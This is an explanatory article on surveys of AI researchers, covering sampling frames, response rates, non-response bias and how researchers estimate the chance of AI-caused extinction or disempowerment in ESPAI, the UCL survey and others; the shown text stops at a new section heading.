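# Surveys of AI researchers and engineers on their jobs, incentives and the dangers of their work

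## Who is surveyed about AI work and its dangers, and what are they asked?

Academics, research institutes and polling organisations survey the people who study or build artificial intelligence. Most of these surveys date from after 2010, and they range from a few dozen respondents to more than four thousand. One of the largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts, in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 wave had 2,778 participants. Another, by a team at University College London (UCL), collected 4,260 usable questionnaires in the summer of 2024.

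### What the questions cover

The organisers of these surveys want to measure four things: employment and incentives, work focus, views on policy and duty, and beliefs about risk.

Questions about employment and incentives cover where people work, why they chose the job and what would persuade them to leave it. The large surveys include few such questions, often only one about the kind of employer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the main paper from the UCL survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared respondents in universities, firms and the public sector because they expected an employer's incentives to influence what its researchers worry about.

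A respondent's work focus is what they spend their working time on, such as making AI systems more capable, making them safer, or applying them to other problems. The UCL team asked how much each person's job involved AI, and three quarters answered "mostly". AI Impacts asked which area of AI respondents had worked in longest.

Some questions are about what governments, companies and researchers should do. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, whose paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, asked how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. The UCL team asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any public text or image, and whether the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their effects.

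AI Impacts asks respondents to express their beliefs about risk as numbers. In one ESPAI question, they estimate the probability that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The UCL team asked people to answer a question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team then sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories.

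Researchers disagree about whether surveys should ask for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions treat AI researchers as having privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and divided they are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on ESPAI's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that policymakers already act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones. Questions about probabilities and questions about worries also measure different things, so someone can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and name misinformation as their biggest worry.

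### An early survey: Müller and Bostrom

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. Most later polls took place at conferences. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "never". Polls at conferences in 2009 and 2011 had 21 and 35 respondents.

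Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, from which these details come, wanted a wider spread of opinion. They were philosophers at the University of Oxford, and between November 2012 and May 2013 they wrote to four groups:

- 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims for the field;
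- 111 people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of whom wanted AI research to return to that goal;
- about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

Each of these is a sampling frame, the list from which a survey's organisers draw the people they invite. Any frame can produce coverage error, the distortion caused by leaving out part of the group under study. For example, Müller and Bostrom would not have invited a programmer at a technology company who had published nothing and attended neither the Oxford nor the Thessaloniki conference.

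In all, 170 of the 549 people invited replied, a response rate of 31%. The rate ranged from 65% among the Oxford conference-goers to 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom attribute the spread to familiarity, since they had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two lists. Response rates are not always comparable across surveys because organisers count answers differently. The UCL survey's rate is 7.6% counting every questionnaire started, and 4.3% counting only those included in the analysis.

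In their letter to the most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom complimented the recipients on their prominence and told them the form would take a few minutes. They said the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many people who agreed with Dreyfus also didn't reply, the results would make the invited experts seem to expect human-level AI sooner than they did. This is non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for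 it by sending personal emails to 28 people who hadn't replied, urging them to respond. Three did. Their answers showed no sign of the bias, but three people are too few to rule it out, as Müller and Bostrom more or less concede.

The survey's main result was that the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also gave, on average, a 31% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. The two conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, put that chance at 35% and 36%, while the Greek association put it at 19% and the most-cited authors at 21%. The average would have been lower if the conference groups had made up a smaller share of the replies.

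Müller and Bostrom worried about wording too. They coined the phrase "high-level machine intelligence", for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", because they thought existing terms would link the questionnaire to one camp or another. One expert still wrote back to ask what a typical human was. Their caution was sensible, because surveys about the future of AI often show framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than by what it asks about. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely. They gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probability at each. The first format produced an answer of 17 years and the second 34.

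AI Impacts also asks about "high-level machine intelligence" but defines it more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 and the later dates from ESPAI are therefore answers to different questions.

### Lists that stand in for a register

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers like the medical registers that surveys of doctors can start from, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that they found no ready list to work from. The lack of a register also makes it harder to adjust the answers afterwards. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Pew could adjust the public's answers to match the country's known make-up by sex, race, education and other characteristics. No such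 benchmarks exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unadjusted and warned that they represent only the people who responded.

So each team finds a substitute, and each substitute has its own blind spots.

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading conferences, where most machine-learning research appears. For the 2023 wave it collected about 21,800 names, everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at five top conferences or in one top journal, and it found email addresses for 92% of them. Outsiders can check such a list, and the people on it have done AI research. But it covers a single year and one style of work, and it mostly misses researchers who publish at specialist meetings. Julian Michael and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2022 for people who publish at computational linguistics conferences. Earlier waves of the AI Impacts survey (ESPAI) drew on only two conferences,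 NeurIPS and ICML, as did a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. In 2023, respondents from the four added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. This suggests that the choice of conference makes little difference, but it doesn't show how people who publish at none of these venues would have answered.

Pew also built its list from conferences, but it included presenters as well as authors, and the 21 conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. This gave people who speak about AI at work but write no papers some chance of being invited. Pew surveyed only residents of the United States, so researchers living in China and Europe were excluded.

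The UCL team recruited through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review or without it, partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too. The team identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language), and invited 99,516 of them, picked at random. This sampling frame is the broadest and loosest of all the surveys. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI from outside. Thirty-two respondents said their job did not involve AI at all. ArXiv also brought in fewer company researchers than one might have hoped, as 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was in English only.

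In 2022, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed researchers at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. They found the names in Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly publications. The survey missed anyone who entered the field after 2020. O'Donovan and colleagues note that it went only to each paper's corresponding author, the person who handles enquiries. This excluded the other coauthors, who probably include many of the engineers.

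A learned society can use its membership list to find respondents. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its members and received answers from 475 people. The list excludes everyone who never joined, and an engineer at a start-up probably has less reason to pay for membership than a professor does.

Graduates with doctorates in AI make a good sampling frame for questions about careers, because a survey team can follow them into companies whether or not they keep publishing. This frame misses people who learned AI on the job or came to it with a degree in physics or mathematics. Frames built from published papers also favor people with doctorates, and 71% of the UCL respondents had a PhD.

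Some organisers do without a list. A convenience sample is a group of respondents whom the organisers chose because they were easy to reach, with no known chance of selection, and an extreme case shows the danger. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University put a version of ESPAI's extinction question to their audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, where the median AI researcher in 2023 had answered 5%. Slightly different wording, answers in bands instead of free numbers and a gap of more than two years may account for part of this. But people who give up an evening to hear about AI and extinction are a peculiar group, and that is likely to be a large part of the story. (O'Donovan and colleagues call their own approach a convenience sample as well, presumably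 because arXiv was a practical choice, although they then drew names from it at random.)

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) required participants to have either graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience in it. The rule is loose, but it admits engineers who never publish. Only 111 people took part, and the study divides them among safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, which leaves few in each group.

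### The missing engineers

All the lists above are drawn from publications, conference programmes, degrees or memberships, which don't record much of the work at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). For example, the engineers who keep a large training run going for months may never author a paper. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow because companies are taking over more of AI research and have an interest in secrecy.

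Coverage error distorts a result only if the missing people would have answered differently, which depends on the question. In Pew's survey, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% among experts at colleges and universities and 39% among those at private companies. Equal numbers from the two groups would have given about 50%, and a sample consisting mainly of company staff would have put it below half. The two groups gave similar answers about their confidence in the government, so the make-up of the sample would have made little difference to that result.

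Even Pew's 39% comes from company people who write papers or speak at conferences, who may not think like colleagues who do neither. Neither recruiting by job nor choosing people for their knowledge of AI risk has solved this problem so far. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), a recruiting firm helped find 30 American technology workers by job function, from engineers to product managers and policy analysts, for group discussions. Only four of them worked on training models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers in several rounds and sees the group's replies in between. Nine of its 272 experts worked at a frontier AI company.

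### The main surveys and the age of their results

| Survey | Fieldwork | Published | Sampling frame | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | 2014 (short version), 2016 | Conference participants, Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | 170 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 2017 (preprint), 2018 | Authors at two conferences | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2021 and 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 524 |
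| ESPAI 2022, Grace and colleagues | June to August 2022 | 2022 (web page), October 2025 | Random half of authors at two conferences | 738 |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 |
| Bao and colleagues | 2022 | October 2025 | US authors in Web of Science | 2,352 |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | January 2024 (preprint), October 2025 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 |
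| UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 2025 (first report), March 2026 | Authors on arXiv | 4,260 |
| Pew Research Center | August to October 2024 | April 2025 | US authors and presenters at 21 conferences | 1,013 |
| AAAI | by early 2025 | 2025 | Members of the association | 475 |

The last column can overstate how many people answered a given question. AI Impacts keeps its questionnaire short by putting most questions to a random part of the sample. Of the 2,778 people in the 2023 wave, 1,714 supplied usable dates for high-level machine intelligence, between 655 and 1,321 answered each version of the extinction question, and only about 250 gave a forecast for any particular task, such as folding laundry. Random allocation keeps these smaller groups representative of all who responded, but their size widens the margin of error. Müller and Bostrom's total counts a few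 people twice because they belonged to more than one of the four groups.

AI Impacts closed the 2023 survey on 24 October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results in a preprint in January 2024, less than three months later. The journal version followed in October 2025, two years after the survey closed. Grace calls journal publication "costly and slow" and prefers to release results early, but the results of the next wave, in 2024, have taken longer. The FAQ, which dates from after the journal version, still described them as "coming soon".

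People still cite older surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report published in early 2026 by the research organisation RAND, used the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey. It cites the survey by its journal date, as "Grace et al., 2025", so readers who go by the citation will think the answers are two years more recent than they are.

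Opinions of this kind can change a lot in two years. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, roughly fourteen months apart, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Their views may well have shifted again before the journal version appeared. The technology certainly changed. Sarma and colleagues count four major new models from four leading companies in the 25 days to 11 December 2025.

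The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing panel of experts that it surveys at intervals, publishing the answers as they come in. It released the first results in November 2025.

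## Who answers, and how much could missing answers distort the results?

The two largest surveys of AI researchers, the UCL survey of 2024 and the 2023 wave of ESPAI, together sent about 120,000 invitations and ended up with about 7,000 responses. If non-response has biased the results, inviting more people won't correct the bias, because the same kinds of people will respond.

### From invitations to data

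The UCL team emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors it had found on arXiv. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team sent two reminders but offered no payment. People started 7,595 questionnaires and finished 5,318. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only the finished questionnaires whose respondents had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which left 4,260.

Of the people invited, 7.6% started the questionnaire, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% as the response rate, citing a formula from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that counts partly completed questionnaires as responses. They note that this is in line with the 8% response rate in Bao and colleagues' survey of American authors. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives the UCL rate as 4% and adds that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed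 questionnaires.

Both sides chose the number that suited them, since Grace leads the rival survey. The lower number is more useful for judging the findings, because the paper's percentages exclude the 2,277 people who gave up partway through the UCL questionnaire.

Grace compares the 4% with ESPAI's 2023 response rate of 15%, but the two rates aren't calculated in quite the same way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts any questionnaire with at least one answer as a response. It also excludes the 1,607 emails that bounced, so it divides by 18,459, while the UCL team divides by everyone it wrote to. The table below gives both rates as shares of all emails sent.

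| Stage | UCL survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Questionnaires opened or started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

(AI Impacts analysed more questionnaires than people finished because it included answers from people who stopped early.) Counted this way, ESPAI's rate was about twice the UCL survey's for questionnaires opened or started, and a little over three times for those analysed. ESPAI's rate is still clearly higher, but the gap is smaller than that between 4% and 15%.

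### Money, reminders and a vague invitation

AI Impacts put much more effort than the UCL team into getting replies from people with no special interest in the subject. It sent an announcement email in early October 2023. On 11 October, to test the effect of payment, it invited 1,003 people with an offer of $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another 1,003 with no offer. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid group. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous by the standards of academic surveys.

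The main invitations went out on 15 October. Reminders followed on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th.

Payment can reduce non-response bias because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinions. It may also create another bias, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large technology company.

AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people's views about danger wouldn't affect whether they took part. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could have found out that the organisers ask about human extinction.

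Grace doubts that many did, and cites an informal test from 2022. Grace sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Some invitations carried no logo. All the combinations produced response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Grace concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the email varied too. The test also couldn't detect whether a logo attracted worried researchers and put off a similar number of sceptics, which would shift the results without changing the response rate.

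Most people who opened the 2023 questionnaire finished it. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages of questions before having to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a given question answered it.

Grace considers the worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions was among the least worried people in the sample. The true median would then be the 45th or 47.5th percentile of the answers given, and both are still 5%. Drop-outs therefore can't explain the 2023 result. The argument is weaker for the 2022 wave, in which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished.

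None of this helps with the roughly 15,000 people who received the email in 2023 and never opened the questionnaire.

### Who answered less often

To learn about the people who didn't respond, AI Impacts looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents online. It recorded each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Grace and colleagues then checked whether the groups that answered less often also held different opinions.

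| Group | How often they answered | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median chance of extinction or similar as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee | 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents |
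| People in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee | Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median chance of extinction or similar of 10%, against 5% for Europeans and North Americans |

Judging by these figures, a sample with the right mix of people would have produced similar results. Women made up only about a tenth of both samples, so missing replies from women can't change the totals much. More replies from Asia would have raised the estimate of danger a little. Joshua Blake, who commented on the results when they came out, wanted AI Impacts to weight the answers to correct for such gaps, but he expected the correction to be small.

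Respondents' citation counts made almost no difference to their opinions, but their years of experience made some. Of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave a 5% or higher chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the median for this group was just below 5%.

The main weakness of the comparison is that AI Impacts could look up people's careers but not their opinions. Of two doctoral students of the same age and sex in the same laboratory, one might delete the email because he finds speculation about the future of AI silly, while the other finds it interesting and replies. Comparing their careers would show no difference between them, but the survey would have lost the kind of answer that critics say is missing. The figures for industry have a similar limit, because the 5% median comes from company researchers who replied.

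### The worst case

Journalists reported the ESPAI results in January 2024. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim was based only on the 15% of researchers who replied to the survey.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) had a response rate of 15%. When Grace summarised the findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, a commenter called lilly objected to the low rate. Lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues defend the rate as normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and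 an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Lilly was unconvinced, because 26% is well above 15% and hardly any other large survey pays so well. A typical response rate also doesn't show that the results are unbiased.

Lilly also pointed out that some medical journals won't publish surveys with low response rates. *JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%. A simple calculation shows why. In this example, a researcher is "concerned" if they give at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. Between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents did so in 2023, depending on the question, so the example uses 40% as a round number.

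Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 people and 150 of them answer, of whom 60 are concerned. If none of the 850 people who didn't reply is concerned, the true share is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all of them are, it is 910 in 1,000, or 91%. Without assumptions about those 850 people, the survey shows only that the true share lies between 6% and 91%.

With a response rate of 70%, the same calculation gives a range of 28% to 58%. A high response rate limits the possible distortion, whatever the missing people think. In the UCL survey, about 3% of those who answered the question about their greatest worry named existential risk, but the true share could in principle be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

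### A more realistic case

Nobody in the dispute believed that the researchers who didn't answer all held the same view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly by asking how large the bias was likely to be, which he framed as how much more likely concerned people were to answer than everyone else.

Call that ratio k, and let t be the true share of researchers who are concerned. Concerned people then make up kt / (kt + 1 − t) of the respondents. Setting this equal to p, the share observed in the survey, and solving for t gives:

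t = p / (p + k(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to an observed share of 40% and an overall response rate of 15%. The last two columns show how often each group must have answered to produce that result.

| k | True share concerned | Response rate of concerned people | Response rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
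| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |

Christiano thought a k of 3 implausibly large and said that even 2 would be surprising. The invitation was about progress in AI, so there was no obvious way for views about risk to have such a strong effect. The biggest gaps AI Impacts had measured, such as the one between academia and industry, were around 1.5. Christiano also cited the piranha problem, the statistical argument that a single behaviour, such as answering an email, can't depend strongly on many separate traits at once, so most of the effects must be small. Christiano guessed that where the survey showed 40%, the true share might be 30%, or 50% if concerned people were less likely to answer.

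This is a good argument against a k of 3, but it is less convincing against 1.5 or 2. A person's opinion on the future of AI is plainly more directly connected to a survey on that subject than whether they work in a university. A vague invitation weakens that connection but doesn't remove it. A k between 1 and 2 seems most likely, but the surveys don't measure it, because that would require the opinions of people who didn't answer.

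How much a given k matters depends on the finding. Even with a k of 3, 18% of AI researchers would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is still a substantial minority. The claim that the *median* researcher gives at least 5% is less robust. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which every respondent received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A k of about 1.4, which is smaller than the gap in response between academia and industry, would bring that share down to half. Any larger k would push the median below 5%, the figure people quote, though not to zero.

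The UCL survey's best-known result holds up better under the same calculation, despite the survey's lower response rate. If people whose greatest worry is existential risk were only a third as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire, their true share would be just under 10%, rather than the 3.4% the survey found. They would still be a small minority. The response rate doesn't appear in the formula because the size of the bias depends on k, and the response rate only determines how large the bias could be in the worst case.

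O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their survey probably has some bias of this kind, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. They don't estimate the size or direction of the bias. The survey came from a university department that studies the social side of science, so it may have appealed more to researchers who already care about that side. It offered no payment to attract other researchers, so the effect could be larger than in ESPAI.

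### Would more money settle it?

Lilly suggested instead inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. Even if the response rate doubled to 30%, the payments would come to $120,000. Lilly estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments in 2023, although the real figure was probably lower because some respondents couldn't receive the money. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted that doubling the payment would put people off and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but the thread contains no answer.

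Christiano, who thought the existing survey easily worth its cost, agreed that paying a smaller group more would be a good way to measure the bias. Grace has since come to a similar view. The FAQ lists non-response bias as one of the survey's real limitations and suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. If 40% of a well-paid group responded and their median answer matched that of the other respondents, critics would have much less reason to object.

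In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 of the about 20,000 people invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to keep such research from leading to campaigns to slow AI down and from drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Twelve people can't tell us much, but we can work out what would follow if they were typical. Grace thinks the poll suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If all of those people are unconcerned and the other non-respondents think as respondents do, then in a survey with a 15% response rate where 40% of respondents are concerned, the true share would be about 37%. So deliberate refusal on this scale would barely matter. A weaker and more common reluctance could matter more. Grace acknowledges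 that someone who says they have no time might have found the time if the subject worried them.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' main reply to its critics relies on a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest of the five options was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". The next was "a little", for people who had come across the topic in conversation a few times. Grace found that respondents who chose one of these two options gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

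The reasoning is that people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, or to have recognised the organisers or guessed what the survey would ask. If the median were high because worried people were more likely to respond, it should drop when Grace leaves them out, but it doesn't.

Activists and professional safety researchers made up too small a share of the sample to explain the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and Grace treats that as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community.

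The check is much weaker evidence against the possibility that sceptics stayed away. Grace can only look at people who answered, so anyone who deleted the email is also missing from the group who had thought little about the subject. Suppose 45% of all researchers in that group would give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe if asked, and that they are one and a half times as likely as the rest of the group to answer a survey about the future of AI, perhaps because they find the topic more interesting. They would then make up 55% of the group's respondents. The median answer would be at least 5%, although the true median for the whole group is lower.

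Some sceptics have also thought about the subject a great deal. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been writing about the limits of AI for decades, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Removing the most engaged respondents from the sample does not correct for the absence of sceptics like him.

The median is an insensitive measure for this test. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, and so many ESPAI respondents wrote 5% that the median can stay there while opinions around it shift. Blake suspected that many of them wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and took 5% as an upper limit on what the median AI researcher really believes. Other statistics change more. In the paper, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. If such people were overrepresented, the share of respondents giving 10% or more would be too high even if the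 overall median stayed at 5%.

Many respondents had given little thought to where machine learning might lead. Christiano thought this complicated the results more than non-response did, because it meant the survey mostly recorded the first reactions of people who knew the field well.

### The fall in response in 2024

AI Impacts ran the next wave of ESPAI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives these recruitment figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

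ESPAI's response rate has fallen with every wave since 2016, to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. This matters because people use the survey to track how opinion changes. In the forum thread, Christiano argued that non-response does less harm to comparisons between years than to the results of any single year. That is true as long as k stays the same. If the mix of people who answer changes, the results can change even if nobody's opinion does.

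The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but a small change in who responded could explain this. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%, and an increase in k by a factor of about 1.2 would produce that whole rise. Opinion may well have changed, given what happened in AI during 2024, but a difference of four percentage points between a survey with a 15% response rate and one with a 10% response rate is weak evidence that it did.

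The organisers also warn that the 2024 wave probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. A higher response rate wouldn't correct this coverage error.

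## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

In the latest wave of ESPAI (December 2024, published in September 2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. Portfolio reports that 1,489 people answered one of three versions of the question. Of these, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

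In October 2023 the median estimate was 5%. Whether researchers really became twice as worried in fourteen months depends on what they were asked and how people tend to answer such questions.

### The four questions

Every respondent gets a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They are told to assume that such machines will exist one day, and to divide a total probability of 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The best is an extremely good one, such as a future in which people flourish far more than now, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are a mildly good outcome, a neutral one and a mildly bad one.

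At the end of the questionnaire, AI Impacts also asks respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without asking them to assume anything about future machines. Each respondent sees one of three versions, assigned at random. In 2023, half saw a general version, which named "future AI advances" as the cause. A quarter saw a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the remaining quarter saw the general version with a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

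The table shows what Grace and colleagues found in 2022 and 2023.

| Question | Answers, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 | Median and mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
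| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | not asked | 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

The 2022 figures are less precise because only 149 people answered the general version that year and 162 answered the version about control. Of these questions, the 2016 survey included only the one with five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the general version of the question hardly changed, so the drop on this one question is weak evidence that researchers grew calmer in the year after the launch of ChatGPT.

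The rise in the median to 10% in 2024 needs the same caution. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median jumps almost directly from 5% to 10% once half the respondents answer at least 10%. In 2023, 47% already did so on the general version of the question. The mean is a better guide to how much the answers changed, and it rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

### Mean, median and the share above 10%

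The mean is so far above the median because an answer can't be lower than zero but can be much higher than 5%. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, very close to the real result for the general version in 2023. The two highest answers account for nearly three quarters of the total.

A few extreme answers can't account for the actual mean of 16.2%, however. Half the respondents gave 5% or less, which contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

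The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks any respondent might be right and wants to weight them all equally, but it is easier to distort. One person who changes their answer from 5% to 100% as a protest raises the mean as much as nineteen people lower it by changing theirs from 5% to zero.

Between 38% and 51% is the share of researchers who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, though it is easy to misread as the probability of one. A researcher can give that answer without expecting a catastrophe, since someone who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen.

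In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Many researchers seem to think that the technology could go very well or very badly and that nobody knows which.

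Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This seems at odds with the other answers, though a researcher could consistently believe it and still give extinction a 5% chance, for example by thinking that the public worries about the wrong dangers. The question doesn't specify which people or which concerns, so it's hard to know what respondents were rejecting.

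### What changes in the retelling

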